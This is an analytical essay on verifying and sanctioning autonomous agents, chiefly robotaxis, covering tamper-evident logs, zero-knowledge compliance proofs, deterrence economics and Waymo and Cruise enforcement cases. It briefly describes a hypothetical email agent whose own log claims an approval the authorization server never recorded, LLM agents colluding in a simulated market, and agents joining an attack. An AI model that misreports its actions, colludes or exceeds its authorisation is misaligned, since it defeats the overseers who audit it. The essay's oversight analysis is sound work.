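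Commitments to sensor data would have helped the DMV in the Cruise case. If every robotaxi had sent the DMV a 32-byte fingerprint of each minute of its recordings, the fingerprints would have come to about 46 kilobytes per car per day, or 180 megabytes for a fleet of 3,900 cars. The DMV would have learned nothing about passengers or trade secrets from the fingerprints. But a video that stopped partway through a minute would not have matched its fingerprint, so the DMV would have known on 3 October that it had not seen the whole minute. The company could still have claimed to have lost the recording, and the law would need a rule about what to presume in that case.

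### An unaltered log with entries missing

A hash chain can reveal changes to the entries in a log, but it cannot reveal an event that nobody entered. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) treats integrity and completeness as separate properties and argues that checking completeness requires a record that the agent does not write.

The paper illustrates this with an invented software agent that emails documents for a firm. The firm requires a signed-in person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment. The agent logs its own actions, an authorization server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs every delivery.

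All three logs are consistent for an email sent on 4 March. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent sent the email three seconds later, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient a second after that.

On 6 March the agent sends a document to a press address. Its own log shows that the user confirmed in the chat window, but the server has no approval for the email. The agent has therefore broken the policy. An auditor who read only the agent's log might have thought that a person had properly approved the email. Zhao does not conclude that the user meant to forbid the email, because the user may well have clicked "yes" in the wrong place.

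For another email, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Nobody can tell whether the email was approved, so its status is undecidable. The three possible answers to a claim about the agent (supported, contradicted and undecidable) correspond closely to the three verdicts that Bulling and colleagues defined for their monitors.

The second and third emails also qualify the earlier point that one bad moment is enough to prove a violation. That holds when the agent did something wrong, such as crossing a line, but if something required is missing, such as an approval, the authority also needs a complete log of the place where it should have been.

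In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the online services an agent calls should record what it does. For each call, the service signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner can then reconstruct what the agent did without trusting the agent or the company that operates it. This is a good solution for software agents, which do much of their work by calling services run by someone else. However, those services must agree to take part, and a service that colluded with the operator could sign a false receipt or withhold one.

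Most of what a driverless car does on the street produces no receipt from another party. The nearest equivalents are records that other people already keep, such as a traffic signal's timing log or footage from a bus. These will cover only some of a car's trips, so an authority can use them to test the car's log but not to replace it.

### Many agents and one incident

When many agents act together, an authority may have complete logs and still struggle to assign responsibility. PeerReview, an older system that *AUDITA* (2026) builds on, had every computer in a network sign its messages into a log that witnesses checked. This guaranteed that the witnesses could irrefutably link any fault they detected to a faulty computer, and that a computer that had worked correctly could always defend itself against a false accusation.

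Both guarantees concern departures from a protocol, a fixed list of what each computer should send and when. AI agents that plan in ordinary language have no such list. Suppose one agent notices a weak password, a second passes it on without comment, and a third uses it to break in. Signed logs would record who sent what to whom, but not whether the second agent was conspiring or summarising its inbox, so they would not be enough to divide the blame.

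Whether blame needs to be divided among individual agents depends on the investigator's purpose. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 agents join an attack on another company's servers. An authority that only wanted to penalise the company would not need to divide the blame among the 600, but the company's engineers would if they wanted to know which instructions or training had led those agents to join in and why the other 400 had not.

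### Proving compliance without showing the data

Companies often have decent reasons for refusing to hand over a log, since it may contain trade secrets and passengers' movements. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties of such a proof. An honest verifier will accept the proof of a true statement. A dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The verifier learns only that the statement is true.

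For a speed limit, the procedure could work like this:

1. During the trip, the car sends the authority a commitment to its speed log.
2. The authority publishes the rule that every speed in the log must be at most 50 km/h.
3. Engineers express the rule as a network of additions and multiplications, which software converts into equations.
4. The company uses the secret log to produce a short proof that the log it committed to satisfies the equations.
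5. The authority checks the proof against the commitment and the rule.

The authority never sees a single speed, and the company can't swap in a slower trip because the commitment would not match.

Hasan and colleagues apply the idea to messages that cars broadcast to each other, for instance to warn of a cyclist behind a building. The proof shows that the message meets a public policy, such as a minimum level of confidence in what the car detected. In one of their case studies, a graphics processor produced a proof in 8 milliseconds and another party could check it in 1 millisecond. The proofs are this fast because they cover the output of the car's perception system, not the neural network that produced it. They cite earlier systems that took 20 to 30 seconds to prove that one image network had run correctly, and up to eight hours for another kind.

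Their method needs a trusted party to generate the keys. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from that process could forge proofs, so a regulator should not let the manufacturer generate the keys alone. The method also works only with whole numbers, so the software multiplies each measurement by a scaling factor and rounds down. With a factor of 100, a speed of 50.009 km/h becomes 5,000 and passes a limit of 50 km/h. That error hardly matters, but with a factor of 1, a speed of 50.9 km/h would also pass. Whoever chooses the factor therefore makes a small decision about how much speeding to tolerate. The West Point programmers made similar decisions without noticing.

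In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) show how a company could prove before deployment that a program will always meet a public specification, while keeping the program secret. Their prototype handles programs written as a graph of states or as simple conditional commands. A robotaxi's learned driving network is neither, so the method might suit the rules that supervise the network better than the network itself.

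A third approach is to let an outsider monitor the system without seeing its data. In some earlier encrypted designs, only the monitored system learned the result, so they would be useless to a regulator. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (2025) describes a design in which the monitor learns whether the system meets the specification, but not what the system did. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) covers checking a finished trace from a log file, which is the situation after an accident. This research is young, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) found "very few works" on private monitoring.

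*Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* also includes a protocol that hides the specification from the system under test. This could help find bugs, because engineers could not tune the system to the test, but a hidden specification would be a poor basis for a penalty, because the accused has to be able to read the rule.

Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar drawback when there is a dispute. The proof shows only that the car complied, not how close it came to the limit or what else was happening on the road. A company could also prove compliance for 999 trips and submit nothing for the thousandth. An authority could require a proof for every trip and ask for the log whenever a proof was missing. Companies would then not have to disclose their logs routinely, but a hearing about a particular trip would still use the actual data.

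### Whether the sensor told the truth

All of these methods start from the data that the sensors and software supply. If mud on a lens hides a cyclist from the car, the chain will preserve the muddy image and the signature will be valid. The company can also prove truthfully that the car kept a safe distance from every cyclist it detected, even if it passed too close to the one it missed.

In the Cruise crash, the car's software did not detect the woman underneath. If the car had kept only a perfectly fingerprinted and signed list of the objects it detected, an investigator might have read that it pulled over with nobody in the way, but the camera footage showed otherwise. Regulators should therefore require companies to commit to the raw sensor data as well as the software's interpretation of it, even though the raw data take up far more storage.

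Raw data can be wrong too, and only an outside record can expose that. An authority could choose moments at random and compare the car's log with records from a signal controller, a roadside camera or its own test vehicle. If 1% of the log's entries were wrong, the chance of finding no error in 300 comparisons would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 clean comparisons would be good evidence that the error rate was below 1%. A company that falsified only the entries around complaints would probably pass this test, so the authority should also check every trip that led to a notice, wherever an outside record exists.

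## Whether sanctions change how agents and their makers behave

Checking logs against outside records costs money. An authority might pay for it just to avoid punishing innocent companies, but it usually also hopes that accurate sanctions will reduce violations. Economists' simple model of when this works assumes that somebody compares the gain from a violation with the expected penalty, but a driverless car may not make this comparison.

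### How wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence

Let g be what an agent gains by breaking a rule and s the size of the sanction. Let q₁ be the probability of a sanction after a violation, and q₀ the probability of one after compliance, which is above zero because monitors make mistakes. An agent that breaks the rule can expect g − q₁s, and an agent that complies can expect −q₀s. A self-interested agent therefore complies when

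g < (q₁ − q₀) × s

Suppose the fine is $400, and the authority fines 30% of violators and 5% of those who complied. The fine then deters any violation worth less than (0.3 − 0.05) × 400, or $100. If better evidence changes those rates to 60% and 1%, the same fine deters any violation worth less than $236.

| Evidence | Violators fined | Compliant agents fined | Fine | Deters gains up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
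| Original | 30% | 5% | $400 | $100 |
| Fewer wrongful fines | 30% | 1% | $400 | $116 |
| More violators fined | 60% | 5% | $400 | $220 |
| Both improvements | 60% | 1% | $400 | $236 |
| Original, with a bigger fine | 30% | 5% | $944 | $236 |

Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because an agent that may be fined anyway has less reason to comply. The economist Ivan Png made this point about court errors in 1986. In the formula, lowering the rate of wrongful fines by one percentage point deters violations as much as raising the share of violators fined by one percentage point.

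The last row shows that an authority with poor evidence can get the same deterrence by raising the fine, but this increases the expected loss for agents that comply. Each time they obey the rule, their expected loss is 5% of $944, or about $47, compared with $4 under the better evidence.

A stricter standard of proof can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Suppose the authority demands more evidence before it fines anyone, and the share of innocent agents it fines falls from 5% to 1%, while the share of violators it fines falls from 30% to 20%. The fine now deters only violations worth up to $76, which is less than before. To keep the original deterrence under the stricter standard, the authority would have to fine at least 26% of violators.

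A badly written formula can remove the deterrent altogether. Under the Munich team's 2017 formula for returning to the right lane, even a car that returned at the first safe moment counted as a violator. If an authority fined every car that failed that check, q₁ and q₀ would be equal, and even a million-dollar fine would give nobody a reason to return sooner.

### Who does the calculation?

A fine for an illegal U-turn can affect a learned driving network only if engineers include fines in its training or in a planner that chooses the car's route. Otherwise, any effect depends on how the people who build and run the car respond.

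A company's violations are often mistakes, and all it gains from them is the money it saves by not preventing them. Suppose a company could prevent 10,000 violations a year by spending $1.5 million on engineering to fix a fault. With the original evidence, each prevented violation saves it $100 in expected fines, or $1 million in total, so a company that cared only about money would not fix the fault. With the better evidence, it would save $2.36 million, so it would fix the fault.

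This version of the model fits a company better than the original fits a car, but it still assumes that the company knows how to fix the fault. If its engineers have tried and failed, a larger fine can only lead the company to stop running its cars where the fault occurs.

### Planners that count penalty points

Some researchers build the sanction into the agent. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes a planner for a simulated car in a small city with 14 locations. Each traffic violation adds one to three penalty points. In non-emergency mode, the car minimises penalties first and then time, and emergency mode reverses that order.

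In one example, the car has to cross the city while a school bus is stopped on one of the routes. In non-emergency mode it waits for the bus, breaks no rules and takes 67 units of time. In emergency mode it goes the wrong way into a "Do not enter" street and speeds on all four stretches of road. It arrives after 30 units with 15 penalty points.

The car clearly responds to penalties, but it does not weigh them as the economic model assumes. In emergency mode it puts time first, so multiplying every penalty by a thousand would not change its route. In non-emergency mode, it would accept any delay to avoid a single penalty point. The designers' choice of priorities matters far more in both modes than the size of the sanction.

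The penalty scale also stops deterring faster driving once a car is 20 mph over the limit, because speeding by 20 mph or more always carries three points. In the example, the emergency car drives at 85 mph where the limit is 25. On the paper's figures, 65 mph would have taken the same time and brought the same points, so neither favored the slower speed. A legislature that caps fines creates the same problem for any agent that has already reached the cap.

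Tummala and Inclezan recognise that a three-point penalty is not enough to protect pedestrians. They suggest giving violations that could harm people a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, and forbidding any plan that incurs it. The 50 points then serve only to mark a plan as forbidden, because the car cannot choose to incur them. This is regimentation, and it worked in their tests. In one scenario, the emergency car stopped for pedestrians, whereas an older planner that looked only for the shortest plan had the car drive past them without stopping.

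They compared the two planners in 14 scenarios in a building and 13 in traffic. The new one chose more sensible speeds but took roughly 4 to 19 seconds to plan a trip in traffic, which is too slow for a car that has to react to something in the road. The simulation penalises every violation and never penalises compliance, so q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0. It therefore can't show how a planner would respond to unreliable evidence. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* mentions earlier agents, by Fagundes and others, that do weigh the probability of detection against the cost of a violation.

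### Setting the fine by watching the traffic

An authority rarely knows in advance how large a fine needs to be. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz propose adjusting it while the system runs. Their example is a circular two-lane road where a car is fined €100 for exceeding 50 km/h and €20 for driving within two metres of the car ahead. Each car has a budget, which is the most it will pay to get what it wants. A "brave" car might be willing to pay €150 to go fast, so a €100 fine would not stop it.

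Because each budget is a threshold, raising a fine may have no effect until it exceeds the budget of many cars at once, when the effect is large. Suppose that 60 of 100 cars have a budget of €50 for a speeding fine, 30 have a budget of €150 and ten have a budget of €500. A fine of €100 stops the first 60 from speeding. Raising it to €140 stops no others, but raising it to €160 stops another 30. If one company owned all 100 cars and gave them the same budget, they would probably all stop speeding at the same fine.

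The researchers also drop the usual assumption that obedience is good for the system. Their program learns from traffic data how obeying each norm affects the city's objectives, depending on how crowded the road is and whether there is an obstacle. It combines this with an estimate of the cars' budgets to choose new fines. They report that the program quickly found the best fines in a traffic simulator.

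This is a promising way to discover that a rule is useless, but it depends on choosing the right objectives. In the example, the city wants cars to complete the loop quickly and few of them to stop, but neither objective accounts for injuries. If speeding helped traffic flow, the program might reduce the fine for it even as more people got hurt. The method also assumes an accurate estimate of what the cars are willing to pay, which a company would have good reason to conceal.

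### Agents that sanction one another

A central authority may be unable to watch thousands of software agents, so some researchers let the agents enforce norms among themselves. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* describes a yogurt plant in which one agent manages a filling station and another controls its valve. If bottles keep getting the wrong amount of yogurt, the station's agent makes the valve's agent adjust its estimate of the flow. After three violations in a row, it tells the valve to clean itself. After five, the agent that runs the plant can stop sending orders to that station or call a person to repair it.

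The paper reports no measurements, so it does not show that the bottles were filled more accurately. But it does show how a sanction can work on a machine that has no interests. Cleaning a clogged valve works by removing the yogurt, not by deterring the valve from clogging again. Taking a station out of service prevents bad bottles for as long as it stays out, whether or not anything has improved. Regulators of driverless cars use both kinds of measure, and neither depends on the car fearing a penalty.

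Somebody also has to make the enforcers do their job. In another example from the paper, an agent called Alice misses a three-second deadline and owes a fine, unless she has an emergency. An agent called Bob then has two seconds to collect the fine, and the system removes him if he fails. The threat of removal works only if something else monitors Bob.

Paying monitors for each violation they find also gives them less reason to check as violations become rarer. Suppose checking an action costs a monitor $1 and finding a violation earns it $50. Checking is profitable only if more than 2% of actions are violations. If deterrence pushes the rate below 2%, self-interested monitors stop checking, and violations become worthwhile again. Natasha Alechina, Joseph Halpern, Ian Kash and Brian Logan have studied ways to reward agents for monitoring one another in open systems such as Wikipedia, where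 people can also disagree about what counts as a violation. California's police officers have a milder version of the problem, since a notice takes time to write and the officer may never learn what came of it.

Describing the sanctions to agents built on language models may not change how they behave. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested such agents in a simulated market where they could profit by colluding. A written instruction against collusion made no reliable difference. Collusion fell sharply when a separate program enforced a public "governance graph", which set out the sanctions and how an agent could return to good standing.

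This is better evidence than the yogurt plant, because it compares a rule that carries consequences with one that does not. It doesn't show whether the agents were weighing expected costs. Researchers could test this by doubling the fine in some runs and doubling q₁ − q₀ in others. An agent that followed the economic model would respond the same way to both.

### Parking tickets on a growing fleet

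Cities have been able to ticket parked robotaxis all along, so parking tickets show how a real company responds to small fines. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, according to figures from the news site Gazetteer SF cited in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 each.

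At that price, the economic model predicts a lot of illegal parking. If the city tickets one illegal stop in 20, each stop costs the company less than $6 on average. A stop is worth making whenever circling the block and keeping a passenger waiting would cost more than $6.

One stretch of road near Pier 39, a tourist attraction, accounted for 577 of the tickets. Telling the cars not to stop there would presumably have been easy, and would have avoided about $66,000 in fines. Waymo may have decided that the spot was worth the fines. Or perhaps nobody who could change the map was looking at the tickets, since the company pays them through a program for fleets. A spokesperson said the company was working to improve its parking.

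The same repetition occurs in Austin on a smaller scale. Digital Trends' *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* cites city records, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, that list 83 tickets totaling $9,325 since 2024. Of these, 64 were for stopping in tow-away zones.

This doesn't prove that the fines had no effect, because the fleet was also growing. Raw counts can mislead, as crashes in Los Angeles show. Waymo reported 69 crashes in the county in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But the newspaper's later analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that crashes per million miles were falling. To judge the parking fines, the city would need to know how many times Waymo's cars stopped and how many of those stops were illegal.

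California's notices of noncompliance carry no fine, but they could deter companies more than a parking ticket does. If halving a fleet for a month costs a company $10 million, and one more notice raises the chance of that by a tenth of a percentage point, the notice costs $10,000 on average. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly thinks a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns (Speedway Media, *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?*, 2026). For this to work, companies have to believe the DMV will use the record.

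### School buses and the first recall

Most official action against Waymo has been recalls, which correct a fault without penalising anyone. When a carmaker recalls a car, owners have to bring it in and the company pays for the repair. Waymo runs its own fleet, so a recall mostly means updating its software and telling NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The publicity may hurt, but Waymo pays no fine and can keep its cars on the road.

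CBS News reported that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The school district in Austin had already told federal regulators about 19 such violations. The district said at least five of them happened after Waymo had updated its software to deal with the problem.

Those five violations more likely happened because the first fix did not work than because deterrence failed. Passing a school bus saves a robotaxi perhaps a minute, and the company risked a child's life and its own reputation each time. It already had strong reasons to fix the fault and had tried to, so a larger fine would probably not have made the fix work.

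The evidence came from a school district, which knows where its buses are and what happens around them, so it could tell that the violations continued after the update. Without this outside evidence, regulators might have had to rely on Waymo to report that its own fix had failed.

### Construction zones and the freeway order

The record on freeway construction zones is more detailed, and it covers a correction, a relapse and a restriction within one year.

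| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April and May | Waymo's cars enter closed freeway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo suspends freeway service |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles |
| July | Its cars start returning to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
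| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs that marked the ramps as closed, according to federal filings that Parks describes in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding some other hazard. The second cause would be hard to fix with a single patch, because a car sometimes should swerve into a closed lane to avoid a crash. The designers have to decide which hazards justify entering a closed lane, just as they have to rank avoiding collisions against staying within double solid lines.

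NHTSA's 17 June letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), records that Waymo reported the defect itself on 12 June and that the remedy was still under development. In the meantime, the company had restricted freeway driving. The recall therefore began with a promise to fix the software, while the restriction kept the cars out of construction zones in June.

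Waymo's cars began returning to freeways in July, and the company expanded its service area in California in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November the three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. A DMV spokesperson said the two incidents behind the order happened on 5 and 6 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

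Only one of the two November incidents is evidence that the June correction failed, because it involved construction zones, which the recall was supposed to deal with. The other involved police vehicles, which the recall did not mention. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

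The DMV's order costs Waymo money, so it may deter the company and its competitors. But the DMV justified it as a way to protect construction workers, not as a punishment, and it works the same way as taking a filling station out of service. A car that is not on the freeway can't drive into a freeway construction zone, whatever its software. The order will therefore prevent these incidents while it lasts, and we can't infer from their absence whether the software has improved.

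Keeping recalls separate from penalties can encourage companies to report defects. Waymo itself reported the defect to NHTSA. If every such report led to a large fine, companies would have a reason to define defects narrowly and report them late. Fewer violations would come to light, which would lower q₁ and could weaken deterrence. The penalties against Cruise avoided this problem because the authorities fined the company for what it left out of its reports.

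### Did the June fix make any difference?

The fault returned in November, but the fix may still have made it less frequent. To tell, we would need to know how far the cars drove on freeways before and after the fix. Suppose that Waymo's cars drove a million freeway miles before the pause and three million after they returned. The rate would have fallen from 13 incidents per million miles to one. But if they drove only 200,000 miles after returning, the rate would have risen to 15. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and the DMV called them recurring. Both descriptions could be true if the cars drove enough miles.

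Companies only have to report total miles, so the DMV would have to ask for freeway miles. It should also ask how many construction zones the cars passed correctly, because a million miles of open freeway wouldn't test the fix.

The incidents can also be hard to count. Three cars with the same software that enter the same closure may have made one mistake three times. A regulator would find three failures since July if it counted cars, but only one if it counted closures. Counting closures is a better measure of how often the software goes wrong, while counting cars better reflects the danger to the people working there.

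Growth may also explain the relapse. An expert quoted in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* expects companies to encounter more unusual situations as they expand. Waymo plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, according to a Reuters report cited by Maxwell. At the current rate of incidents per car, the total would rise fivefold, and Waymo would have to cut that rate by 80% to keep the total constant.

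### What a comparison would need

To learn whether a sanction changed anything, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Waymo's freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin might have provided a comparison for the freeway order, because the DMV has no authority in those cities. But Waymo suspended those rides too, perhaps out of caution or to avoid similar orders elsewhere, so none of its cars are carrying passengers on freeways outside the order's reach.

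California's notices raise a similar problem. A researcher could compare violations per million miles in California and Arizona before and after 1 July 2026. If the rate fell from ten to seven in California and from ten to eight in Arizona, the notices would seem to have prevented one violation per million miles. But Waymo can use the same software in both states. If a notice in San Francisco led to a fix that also improved driving in Phoenix, the comparison would understate the notices' effect.

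Even this comparison would need data that are not yet public. As of mid-November, no official count of the notices issued since July appears to have been published. The California DMV planned to include notices in companies' regular reports, so a count should eventually exist. The DMV's public explanation of the freeway order cites the incidents but no notices, so it is unclear whether the new procedure played a part.

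If the number of notices falls in 2027, the cars may be driving better, or officers may have stopped writing notices because they seemed to have no effect. A city could distinguish between these explanations by having trained observers, or cameras at fixed junctions, record violations independently of the police.

The threat of a penalty complicates the comparison further, because a company may change its behaviour before anyone penalises it. In July 2026 NHTSA sent a letter about driverless cars that interfere with emergency crews. A bill in Congress would turn the letter's requests into duties with civil penalties, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If companies improve while the bill is pending, the improvement could be due to the letter, the bill, California's rules or ordinary engineering.

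The effect of the most severe sanction so far is just as hard to judge. Cruise still had neither of its driverless permits more than two years after the crash, when a California State Assembly hearing paper reviewed the industry. Its robotaxis broke no traffic rules in that time because they were not carrying passengers without a driver. If the sanction persuaded another company to hand over a complete video, there would be no withholding to record.

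Testing whether a fix works is much easier than testing whether a sanction deters. Waymo still tests its cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV could have the old and new software drive through the same set of staged closures, some with missing cones or a stalled truck in the open lane. If the old version entered 30 of 300 closures and the new one entered none, the DMV would have good evidence that the fix worked on closures of that kind. It could repeat the test after each major update without knowing whether Waymo had improved the software out of fear of a sanction.
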